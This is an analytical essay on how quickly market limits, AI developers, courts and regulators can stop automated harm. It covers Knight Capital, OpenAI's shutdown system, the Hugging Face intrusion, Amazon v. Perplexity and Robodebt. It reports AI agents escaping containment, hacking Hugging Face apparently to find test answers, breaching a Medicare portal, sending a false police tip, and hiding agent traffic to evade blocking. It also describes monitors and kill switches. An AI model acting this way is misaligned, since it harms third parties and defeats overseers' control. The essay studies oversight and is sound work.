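Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a router function called Power Peg, but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the software to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

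The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

At 9:30 customers' orders began reaching the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg could not record that it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or give automatic warnings, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

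Knight's technicians then looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still held the old code and began to make the same error as the eighth.

By about 10:15, when the orders stopped, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares that Knight did not own. Knight lost an average of $115 per trade, or about $10 million a minute. Outside investors had to put in $400 million within days to keep the firm in business.

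Knight detected the problem very soon after trading began. Its staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong, because the firm had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system before diagnosing it.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight on October 16, 2013, 441 days after the failure. During the failure, Knight lost that much every 70 seconds on average. Even a penalty imposed at 10:16 on the morning of the failure would have come too late to reduce the loss.

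Knight's story weakens the case for relying on the threat of liability to make firms careful. Most of the loss was Knight's own money, so it had a reason to prevent the error without a court holding it liable. The precaution it skipped was having one employee check another's work. It had not imagined this failure. Ten months earlier, it had lost almost $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices from test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could go wrong in a similar way.

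Before-the-fact rules did not protect Knight either. An SEC rule requiring automatic checks on orders had been in force for about a year, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### The automatic limits regulators chose

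The SEC adopted that rule, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange and to block any that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. The broker must also block orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

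Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a firm-wide limit of $200 million would have blocked further orders after 81 seconds. If losses had grown in step with the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million instead of $460 million. Enforcing the limit would not have required any information about Power Peg.

Exchanges apply other limits. The best known are circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In 2010 the first market-wide breaker in the US required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones share index. The Dow fell about 9% in the Flash Crash that year, so the breaker did not trigger. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which halts trading for 15 minutes. The market reached that threshold four times in March 2020.

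For single stocks, regulators added price bands. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, explains that exchanges may not execute a trade more than a set percentage above or below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5%, 10% or 20% for most stocks, and wider for very cheap ones. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The SEC also banned the one-cent placeholder offers.

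Since January 2018, European Union rules have required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange at once. The firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Its trading system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated automatic executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

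A kill function shortens only the time it takes to correct a problem, because a person still has to decide to use it. Knight's staff could have cut the connection much earlier than they did. Pre-trade checks, circuit breakers and the repetition limit replace the human decision with a threshold, so a machine both detects the problem and stops it. But the threshold will sometimes halt sound trading.

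These limits also don't change how the trading program makes decisions. They sit between the program and the market, and would work just as well on a program whose designers had given no thought to other people. For the argument about AI agents, this means a safeguard can be as fast as the machine without being part of how the machine makes its choices.

### Where AI agents differ from trading programs

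Trading programs and AI agents share the features that made Knight's loss so large. Both act faster than anyone can supervise and repeat an error until something stops them, and one bad update can break many machines at once. But several of the conditions that make automatic limits work in markets are missing elsewhere.

Every E-Mini order passes through CME's computers, so CME can stop all E-Mini trading in one place. An AI agent might send emails through one company, move money through another and store files with a third, and none of them would see enough to recognize the pattern. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, those servers are the closest equivalent to an exchange, because the agent has to send them a request before each step. If an operator has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, no outsider has a single point of control. Such a point is unusual even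 in finance, as the chaotic trading in individual shares after the E-Mini pause showed.

A limit also requires something to measure. A computer can compare a trade's price and size with a threshold in a fraction of a second, but a false debt notice looks just like a true one. A cap on the total number of notices would limit the damage, but a cap on false notices alone would require knowing which debts were real, which is what the agent got wrong.

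Exchanges can reverse trades as well. This is easiest when everyone knows the standard in advance. After the Flash Crash, CME Group asked for uniform rules on cancelling clearly mistaken trades. Under the stricter rules that followed, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Banks can also reverse some payments. But once someone has read a threatening email or a stranger's leaked medical records, nobody can reverse that.

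Another difference is who loses money while the error continues. Knight was losing $10 million a minute and wanted to stop as soon as it could. Other traders were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading, though some of the affected traders got a better price as a result. The collection agency receives $180 whenever a stranger pays a debt they do not owe, so its accounts look better the longer it fails to notice the error. The speed with which financial firms detect their own errors may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly companies detect errors whose cost falls on third parties.

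### How fast a developer can stop its own agents

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering that kept it off the internet and used that gap to ask an outside chatbot a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Stopping the model took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, and detection accounted for less than a tenth of that time.

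OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and in November it described a new shutdown system. The company's *Control Room* says the system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and set out the company's safeguards from training to public release.

A model produces its output in steps, and each step requires a request to OpenAI's servers. When a monitor or an employee orders a stop, the system marks the job as cancelled, and the servers reject its next request, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains. The 35 seconds arise because the servers store earlier permissions briefly before rechecking them. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject every request until it works again. The stop works even if researchers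 haven't written a shutdown feature into their own programs.

With this system in place on September 20, the whole process could have taken less than 19 minutes: 15 for the alert, three for the acknowledgment and 35 seconds for the stop, if the employee had ordered the stop at once. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, which would shorten the process by only about 3%.

The amount of harm also depends on how quickly monitors raise an alert and staff respond. In August OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a policy that also requires staff to clear a flag within 30 minutes or pause the activity. The pause is the useful part of this policy because it stops the run even if nobody has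 worked out what caused the alert. Knight's router was left running until somebody could explain the fault. Monitoring at this level uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

The agent system that takes 2 million actions a day takes about 810 in 35 seconds. On average, fewer than one of them goes wrong, and the harm is about $32. If detection and decision take half an hour each, the harm comes to about $3,300. If nobody notices for ninety days, it reaches $7.2 million.

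The 35-second figure also applies only to research models, and it counts from the moment the system receives an instruction to halt a job, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. OpenAI has separate emergency procedures for the models it sells to the public and has not published a comparable time for them. Stopping a model's output does not recall emails an agent has already sent, and it may not end a program the agent has already started on someone else's computer.

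Monitors of this kind also check a model's reasoning for signs that it is trying to evade a restriction, though OpenAI accepts that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's motives. They would find no such signs in the debt collection agent's reasoning, because the agent is trying to do its job. Only the people who receive the notices, or someone who compares them with the original bills, can discover the error.

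日本時事新聞 notes that after a public release, OpenAI relies partly on investigating suspicious accounts after the fact, because there are far more users and tasks than before. News of an incident can also be slow to reach the people it affects. In June 2026, one of the company's agents got past the restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it in September.

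## How long courts and regulators take, and how fast they can move

The median civil case that goes to trial in a US federal court takes close to three years to get there, according to the judiciary's recent statistics. Fewer than one civil case in a hundred reaches trial. Most end in a settlement, a dismissal or a ruling on written arguments, and the median for all civil cases is under a year. A claimant whose opponent won't settle may face the longer wait, plus the time for any appeal. An AI agent doing $80,000 of damage a day for three years would do about $88 million of damage.

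Large regulatory investigations can take much longer than the 441 days between Knight Capital's failure and its penalty. Ireland's Data Protection Commission regulates many of the biggest technology companies for the whole European Union because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It began investigating TikTok's transfers of Europeans' data to China in September 2021 and announced a €530 million fine in May 2025, more than three and a half years later. In January 2023, it announced its decision on a complaint about how Facebook obtained its users' consent, which had been made on May 25, 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect.

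Some of this time protects defendants. A company needs it to read the complaint, find its records and dispute what it thinks is wrong, and a court that skipped those steps would punish the wrong company more often. The rest is mostly waiting in a queue, which people have long complained about. Blycha and colleagues open their paper with the legal scholar Roscoe Pound's 1910 call for a "speedy, cheap and efficient" way of applying the law.

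These figures all measure the wait for a final result, so they are a better guide to payment time than to stopping time. The law can shorten stopping time only if somebody learns of the harm early and a judge or regulator can order a halt before the case ends.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets, is the best-documented agent incident of 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped the isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the hacking ran from July 9 to 13 and involved more than 17,600 actions. California later said that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according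 to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Spread over two and a half days, 17,600 actions is about one every twelve seconds.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, closed the security hole and removed the attacker. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

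| Date (2026) | Event | Days since July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Hacking begins | 0 |
| July 13 | Hacking ends | 4 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | 7 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 12 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident | 48 |
| September 29 | A nonprofit law group sues OpenAI | 82 |
| September 30 | California serves an investigative subpoena | 83 |
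| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 130 |

Every court filing in the table came at least eleven weeks after the hacking ended. Even a judge willing to issue an order within the hour would have had no defendant to name until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. The suits can affect only later incidents, and OpenAI had another incident before anybody sued, when its research model got past the internet filter on September 20.

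Federal agencies have moved less visibly. By October 1 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had harmed consumers, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by the Korean outlet 아이뉴스24. The inquiry extends beyond the break-in and does not by itself require any company to change anything.

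Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the September suit. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of disabling its agents' cyber safeguards and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. The group argues that employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through willful blindness. A California law passed in 2025 helps the group by barring defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

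LASST sued over the hacking of another organization, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property. LASST says the incident diverted its work and resources, and the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The law does not give private plaintiffs damages, so a victory would bring an injunction but no compensation for Hugging Face.

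California's own complaint adds a claim of public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

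The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. Unlike a capped penalty such as the one in California's S.B. 53, per-violation penalties can therefore grow with an agent's speed, but only if a judge accepts the larger count.

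California filed its complaint 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for a government lawsuit. It could move that quickly in large part because the two companies published what happened. Without OpenAI's announcement, California might still have been trying to identify whom to sue.

### Being told late and acting late

Officials can respond late because nobody told them, or because they were slow once they knew. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned who was responsible twelve days after the hacking began. Almost all of the remaining delay came after that disclosure.

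The June breach of the Australian Medicare portal followed the opposite pattern, because the government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The public learned of the breach on about September 23, the date of the BBC story that plaintiffs cite in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). For about three months, even an Australian regulator with unlimited staff and an emergency judge on call could not have acted. A duty to report the breach might have shortened that delay.

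In its October warning to developers, the White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, listed "delayed notification" first among the failures it would not tolerate, Stanciuc reported. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a false tip to police during testing. The warning as reported did not specify a number of days, so a company could not tell from it when a notice becomes late.

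Some laws set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the GDPR, a company has to report most breaches of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. California's S.B. 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Both deadlines run from when the company finds out, so neither would have started during the days in July when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agents were doing.

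More reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though not necessarily AI agents acting on their own.

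If the regulator had enough staff to examine 200 reports a month, it would have finished about 107 in those 16 days and accumulated a backlog of more than 720. A report arriving on October 17 would wait more than three and a half months to be examined, even if no urgent cases were put ahead of it. With twice the staff, the regulator would still fall further behind for as long as reports arrived at October's rate.

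American enforcers may also have more cases than they can investigate quickly. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of AI agents misbehaving. At one working day per case, 80 investigators would need a full year to get through 20,000 cases. Most of these cases probably harmed nobody, and an agency can sort them by severity or use AI to read them. But when the harm is scattered, the agency often has to investigate a case to learn how serious it is.

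### Orders before the trial

Courts can act before a trial. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the defendant, can last until the case ends.

An order of this kind could have come in time to help the people who received the false debt notices, because they had ten days to pay. If somebody with a lawyer had noticed the pattern by the third day, a judge could have heard the case that day and told the agency to stop collecting and write to everyone again.

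To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a claimant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors the order, and that the order is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relaxes the first requirement when the balance of hardships tips sharply in the claimant's favor. The claimant then only has to raise serious questions about who should win, but must still meet the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest.

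Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows how this test applies to an agent. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click next. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this when the assistant appeared there.

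Amazon could have blocked Comet's AI assistant without a court order if Perplexity had labeled the assistant's traffic. Browsers can identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text, but Perplexity chose not to use text that would reveal an active AI agent. Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal hacking statute and its California counterpart, and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on March 9, 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. She barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day (2026), a law firm. Amazon got the order in about four months, whereas a trial might have taken three years.

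The order apparently never took effect. Judge Chesney suspended it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it until the appeal was over. On August 4 the appeals court threw it out. Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to win. The panel reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The assistant was a tool, so on these facts the shopper using it was the person who had accessed Amazon.

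The panel also held that the other parts of the test favored Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10. The case has gone back to Judge Chesney, and Perplexity's assistant can keep shopping at Amazon in the meantime.

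The courts spent ten months deciding whether to provisionally stop an AI agent, even though the defendant was known, a written warning preceded the launch, the claimant had almost unlimited money for lawyers, and the appeal was expedited. The judges spent much of that time on the question of who is responsible for what an AI agent does, on which Judge Smith found "little to no existing caselaw". Later cases on the same question should move faster.

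The answer may cause a bigger problem than the delay. If the user is the one who accesses the website, a website that objects to an agent may have no hacking claim against the company that runs the agent, and would have to bring thousands of lawsuits against its own customers instead of one against that company. The panel limited its ruling to the facts before it, and those facts differ from the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI ran the agents itself with no outside user. The argument there is likely to be about what OpenAI's staff knew.

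Amazon's case also shows the risk of ruling quickly. Judge Chesney had only limited evidence and a new legal question, and the appeals court concluded that she had answered it wrongly. If her order had taken effect in March, shoppers would have lost a lawful service for almost five months. A defendant can ask the judge to make the claimant post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake, but Judge Chesney did not require one.

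### Regulators in a hurry

Regulators can also act before they finish investigating. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of the announcement.

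The authority then published a list of conditions, and the service came back on April 28, after OpenAI gave users clearer information and a way to object to the use of their data. The authority had taken ten days to stop the conduct, but it did not fine OpenAI for it until December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. OpenAI said it would appeal the €15 million fine.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has shown a similar range of speeds. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court over the social network X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot. X agreed within days to suspend this use. But it had been processing the posts since May, and the suspension did not remove whatever the model had already learned from them.

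Both regulators knew which company to address, and each company controlled its system from its own servers. Neither regulator had to discover the problem, because OpenAI had announced the ChatGPT fault itself and X's use of the posts had become public. If an agent sends wrong bills without drawing attention, a regulator won't use its emergency powers until somebody complains.

### One order, many copies

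When a single company controls an AI system, a court order can change the whole system at once. Judge Chesney's injunction named one defendant, but it would have disabled the assistant on Amazon for every Comet user, because each user's copy depended on instructions from Perplexity's servers. A human sales force would have needed retraining one person at a time. Central control can spread a correction to every copy, just as it can spread a mistake. But corrections don't reach models that people run on their own machines, a limit that also applies to OpenAI's new shutdown system.

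An order has to be directed at someone the law holds responsible. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google is liable for the AI summaries at the top of its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google argued users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defenses and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Under that reasoning, a judge can direct an order about a false summary at one company, which can then remove it for everyone who searches.

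Removing one falsehood does little about the rest. Schneier applies an error rate of about 10%, taken from tests early in 2026, to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. If one in five did, there would still be about 3,200 wrong summaries a second. Most of those errors are harmless, but nobody could litigate even the harmful ones individually. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender, is suing in Ontario. An order in his favor could correct Google's summaries about him, but it would not by itself protect the next person.

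A judge could instead order Google to reduce its error rate or withdraw the summaries. Such an order would protect far more people, but it would be harder to write. The court would have to do a regulator's work by deciding which errors count, how to measure them and how many are acceptable, and then checking whether Google complied.

### Suits to prevent future harm

Several of the 2026 suits ask courts to intervene before the next incident. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, accusing the company of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance. On September 28 it asked a court in Highlands County for an immediate order (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The order would require OpenAI to stop developing new models until it had guardrails from a third party, and would bar it from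 offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Attorney General James Uthmeier says the company is unable to regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). By early December, more than two months after the request, the court had apparently not ruled.

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the broadest suit. They asked a San Francisco court to freeze work on the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Like LASST, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST's founder is one of their lawyers. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled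 (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)).

If courts granted requests for injunctions against AI companies' future conduct, the law would no longer act only after the harm. Such an injunction works much like a before-the-fact rule, except that a judge writes it for particular companies at the request of whoever sued. The plaintiffs do not need to wait for Congress, and they can ask the court to punish a company that disobeys.

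Proof is harder to get. Under the federal test, the Supreme Court held in 2008, plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. California's courts apply a somewhat different test, but they also weigh the harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order against the harm the order would do. Florida can cite people it says ChatGPT has already hurt, and LASST can cite a break-in that OpenAI admits. The four nonprofits also cite past incidents, but much of their case for a freeze rests on catastrophes that have not happened. Their best evidence is that the executives of the companies they are suing have predicted such catastrophes.

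California has an advantage over the private groups. Under a rule the state Supreme Court adopted in 1983, when a government body seeks an injunction under a statute that provides for one and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. If California asked for an injunction before trial and met those conditions, OpenAI would have to show that the restrictions would harm it that severely.

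A court also has to tell the defendant what to do. LASST wants OpenAI barred from knowingly causing unauthorized access to computers and from unfair business practices in general. American judges are reluctant to order a company just to obey the law, because such an order is no clearer than the statute about what is forbidden. It would not have helped OpenAI's engineers in July, because they did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face. A more useful order would require an isolated test network, a monitor, and a time limit for responding to the monitor's alerts. The judge would need expert help to choose these requirements.

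A freeze would bind only the companies before the court and those who knowingly help them evade it. A laboratory in another country could continue its work, and so could anyone who had already downloaded a capable model.

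## One fault, many victims, few claims

Amazon and California could sue because each knew what had happened and who was to blame, and could pay for lawyers. When an agent costs many strangers a small sum each, there may be no claimant who meets all three conditions.

### Correlated error

Forty thousand clerks who each handle 50 cases a day handle 2 million in total, as many as the agent system in the earlier example. If they get 0.1% of cases wrong, they make 2,000 mistakes a day. The causes vary. One clerk misreads a date, another is tired, and a third never learned the rule about name changes. An average clerk makes a mistake once every 20 working days, and if the mistakes are independent, the daily total falls between about 1,910 and 2,090 on 95 days out of 100.

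Agents running on a single model share its faults. Suppose one case in ten involves a recent change of address, and an update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes the agents mishandle every such case. The average is again 2,000 mistakes a day (1% × 200,000), but all of these mistakes come from the one update in 100 that has the fault, which causes 200,000 on its first day. This is a correlated error, in which many copies of a system make the same mistake because they share a model or a rule.

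A second check is much less likely to catch an error of this kind. If another clerk reviews each case and independently makes mistakes at the same rate, both will be wrong about once in a million cases, so two bad cases a day get through. A second copy of the faulty model would approve all 200,000. Victims face the same problem if the operator also uses the model to answer their complaints.

A badly written manual can also mislead all 40,000 clerks at once, so the contrast is not absolute. When a fault is shared, the operator can search its records for every case it affected, and any victims who reach court can ask it to decide the same question.

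### The decision to sue

Most victims of a small automated error do nothing. Like the recipients of the false debt notices, they may not recognize the mistake or be able to trace it, and suing may cost more than they could win.

A person who cares only about money sues if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of winning, L is the loss the person could recover, and C is the cost of bringing the claim. Suppose a billing agent wrongly takes $30 from each of a million people, and a claim costs $400 in fees and lost time. Even someone certain to win would be spending $400 to get back $30. The agent does $30 million of harm, and nobody sues. A person with an even chance of winning would have to lose more than $800 before a suit made sense. A damages multiplier could raise L, but a court can apply one only if somebody brings a case.

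The same calculation affects whom people sue. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives the hypothetical example of a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and a few of the agents then defame competitors. The company, the start-up that built the agents and the developer of the underlying model might all share the blame. An injured competitor has the most reason to sue the developer, which probably has the most money, whether or not it was the most careless.

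Some people sue on principle, but a company is unlikely to factor them in when deciding how much to spend on testing.

### How often injured people claim

The best-known evidence that victims often don't file claims comes from medicine. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers drew a random sample of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Physicians read the records and judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether negligence was the cause. The researchers then checked statewide malpractice claims for the same patients. Of the 280 patients judged to have been injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. The rate was about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the whole state.

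The researchers estimated that patients across New York State filed about 3,600 malpractice claims and suffered about 27,000 negligent injuries. In most of the claims they sampled, the reviewers did not think negligence had injured the patient, so the claims covered only a small share of the negligent injuries. Around 70% of all treatment injuries caused disability lasting less than six months, so some patients had little to gain by suing. Others probably never learned that the treatment had hurt them, because they were already ill. Someone whose loan application fails after an AI agent misreads a document is in much the same position, because applications often fail anyway.

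A class action is supposed to solve the problem of small claims by letting one person sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If the million people who each lost $30 sue together and the case costs $3 million, it's worth bringing once the chance of winning exceeds 10%. But when people have to file a claim to be paid from a settlement, most don't. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) analyzed 149 large consumer cases, mostly from 2013 to 2015, using data the agency ordered from seven of the largest US companies that administer settlements. In the cases that required claims, the median share of people who filed one was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest cases had lower rates.

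The share of people who filed a claim depended on how the administrator contacted them. About 10% filed after receiving a packet with a claim form in the mail, 6% after a postcard and 3% after an email. The amount of money on offer had no clear relation to the share who claimed. In a companion experiment, the FTC showed people emails about a settlement, and fewer than half understood that they were about a settlement or refund rather than a promotion. Years of fraudulent email have presumably taught people to ignore messages that offer them money.

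When the FTC wins refunds itself and has a customer list, it simply mails checks, and 67% of recipients cash them. Applied to the million people who each lost $30, these rates give very different results:

| Route to compensation | Share of victims who collect | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lawsuits | 0% | $0 |
| Class settlement, claim invited by email | 3% | $0.9 million |
| Class settlement, claim form sent by mail | 10% | $3 million |
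| Checks mailed without a claim | 67% | $20.1 million |

The table assumes that everyone who files a claim gets the full $30, which overstates what people receive, because administrators reject some claims and some people never cash the check. The cases behind the rates also differ in ways other than the form of notice, so a company that switched from email to paper might not triple its response. All the class action rates cover only harm that somebody discovered, sued over and settled.

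People on both sides of the argument over class actions use figures like these. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* concludes that settlements should pay people without requiring a claim wherever possible, because victims want the money but the paperwork stops them. Jones Day (2020), which often defends companies, calculated that class members get an average of 23% of the money in settlements that require claims, with the rest going to lawyers, expenses and charities. Paying people without a claim suits automated harm fairly well, because an agent's operator often has a record of whom it charged and how much.

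### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The system, which became known as Robodebt, shows the harm that one error repeated across many cases can do when each victim has to challenge it alone.

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software divided the total equally among the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated a difference as a possible overpayment. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, would have correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The software would have spread the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and counted A$500 of earnings in every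 one.

The method was accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits often don't have. Recipients then had to disprove the result. The software sent a letter asking for an explanation, and anyone who didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, could be given a debt. The government collected by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring private debt collectors. It unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment that approved the first class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). The average demand was about A$4,100.

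A recipient could challenge a debt before an administrative tribunal without paying a fee, and those who did so often won. Murphy noted that the tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. Each decision dealt with one person's debt. The government neither changed the rule nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the matter for everyone. The tribunal did not publish its first-instance rulings in these cases, so other recipients had no easy way to learn about them.

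Stopping Robodebt took more than four years and two lawsuits. The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on November 19, 2019, and eight days later, in a separate test case, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid. In 2020 it reduced all such debts to zero, and the prime minister apologized, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

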